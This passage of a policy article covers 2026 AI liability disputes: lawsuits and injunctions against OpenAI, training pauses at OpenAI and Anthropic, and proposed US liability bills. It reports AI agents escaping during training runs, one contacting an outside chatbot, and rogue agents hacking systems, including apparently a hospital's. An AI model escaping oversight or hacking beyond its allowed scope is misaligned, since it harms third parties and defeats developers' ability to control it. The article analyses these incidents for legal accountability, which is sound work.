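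An injunction also binds only the companies in the case. If a court slowed OpenAI, its competitors could continue testing as before, although they might take more care to avoid being sued next. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an order against OpenAI would persuade the whole industry to change how it develops models.

Courts do not seem to have ruled on any of these three requests by early December. Florida's had been pending for more than two months, even though a temporary injunction is meant to be quick.

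### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both acted before LASST brought what seems to be the first public lawsuit seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue agents. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped its external hacking evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California says OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most advanced models. Florida asked for its injunction on 28 September, and LASST sued on 29 September.

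This order of events suggests that the escapes, rather than the lawsuits over the break-ins, prompted the pauses. But as Weil argues, a company can worry about lawsuits before anyone files them. OpenAI was facing Florida's earlier lawsuit and California's demand for information. Its lawyers would also have known that carrying on after several escapes could look reckless to a jury. Customers, investors and the prospect of new laws also gave the companies reasons to stop, so the pauses are weak evidence for or against liability.

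The September pause had some value as a legal defence. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT rischia lo stop* reports that when Florida asked for the injunction, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the pause and promised not to resume until the company had added safeguards. A judge may see less need to order a company to stop something it has already stopped, although the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

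### Bills that would settle the rule

A legislature could settle the rule without waiting for courts to decide cases. At a hearing on 30 September, senators from both parties argued that civil and criminal liability would give AI companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Most of the proposals in Congress would still make claimants prove a defect or a failure to take care.

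| Proposal | What a claimant would have to prove | Could third parties benefit? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | A defect, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product | Probably | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | That the developer lacked reasonable safeguards, or that the operator's agent caused damage recklessly | Yes, if the harm came from hacking | Announced by two senators, October 2026 |
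| CLAIM Act | Unclear | Yes | House draft, October 2026 |
| Blackburn's draft | Negligence, a defect or a broken promise about the product | Probably | Senate discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | That the model caused catastrophic harm | Yes | Model text, July 2026 |

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* lists strict liability among the bill's four grounds for a claim. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes it as liability for unreasonably dangerous defects present when the developer deployed the system. The hospital families would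 therefore still have to show that the model had such a defect.

The AI LEAD Act would make a defect easier to prove. A court could infer one from circumstantial evidence if the harm was the kind such defects ordinarily cause. Claimants could also win without describing a safer alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". But the bill might not have helped Hugging Face, because it gives the right to sue to individuals and public officials, and OpenAI had not deployed the agents as a product.

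The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. If developers thought it likely to pass, they would have a reason to be careful now. But Mondaq notes that applying a law to past conduct raises concerns about fairness and due process, so developers might expect a court to strike down that provision.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk, developers who knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack would be liable, and could face criminal charges, if they failed to take reasonable safeguards against it. State and federal attorneys general could also ask courts to block such conduct. Someone who knowingly ran an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused damage through hacking.

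This rule is much closer to negligence than to strict liability, but it would still encourage testing. If a developer had reason to know what its agents could do, it could not escape liability by skipping a hacking test and saying it did not know. The rule would also suit the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking ability and had turned off some of its safeguards. The bill's main weakness is that it deals only with hacking, so it would not cover a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

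Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released her draft CLAIM Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue. Strict liability would achieve that, but so would a rule that made negligence easier to prove.

The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill comes much closer to what Weil wants. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm its model caused, and victims would not have to prove a defect. If several frontier developers contributed to the harm, victims could recover full damages from any one of them. A developer that published its model's weights would be strictly liable, for five years, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from copies and modified versions.

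The model bill would also exempt businesses that use frontier models or build on them. The exemption matters because developers can try to pass their costs to customers by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract can't stop the hospital patients from suing the developer, but it could let the developer demand the money back from a smaller company that used its model.

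### Prospects in the new Congress

Any federal bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor. Hawley and Murphy will still be in the Senate.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Some Republicans, including Hawley and Blackburn, want developers to face more liability.

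President Trump is a bigger obstacle. He has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. He might be more open to a liability bill than to a testing law because a liability bill would not require a new agency, but it would still let people sue the companies he wants to leave alone.

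Liability also competes with other plans for AI legislation. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to combine new liability rules with incident reporting and the power to halt dangerous models. As Lau and colleagues point out, states may move faster than Congress, and Democrats have just won full control of six more state governments.

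Even if Congress passed a liability law in 2027, judges would have to interpret its wording. A law based on "reasonable safeguards" would require them to decide which safeguards were reasonable for each new kind of model. A law making developers pay for all catastrophic harm their models cause would leave fewer questions to dispute, though the parties could still disagree about what counted as catastrophic and whether the model had caused the harm.
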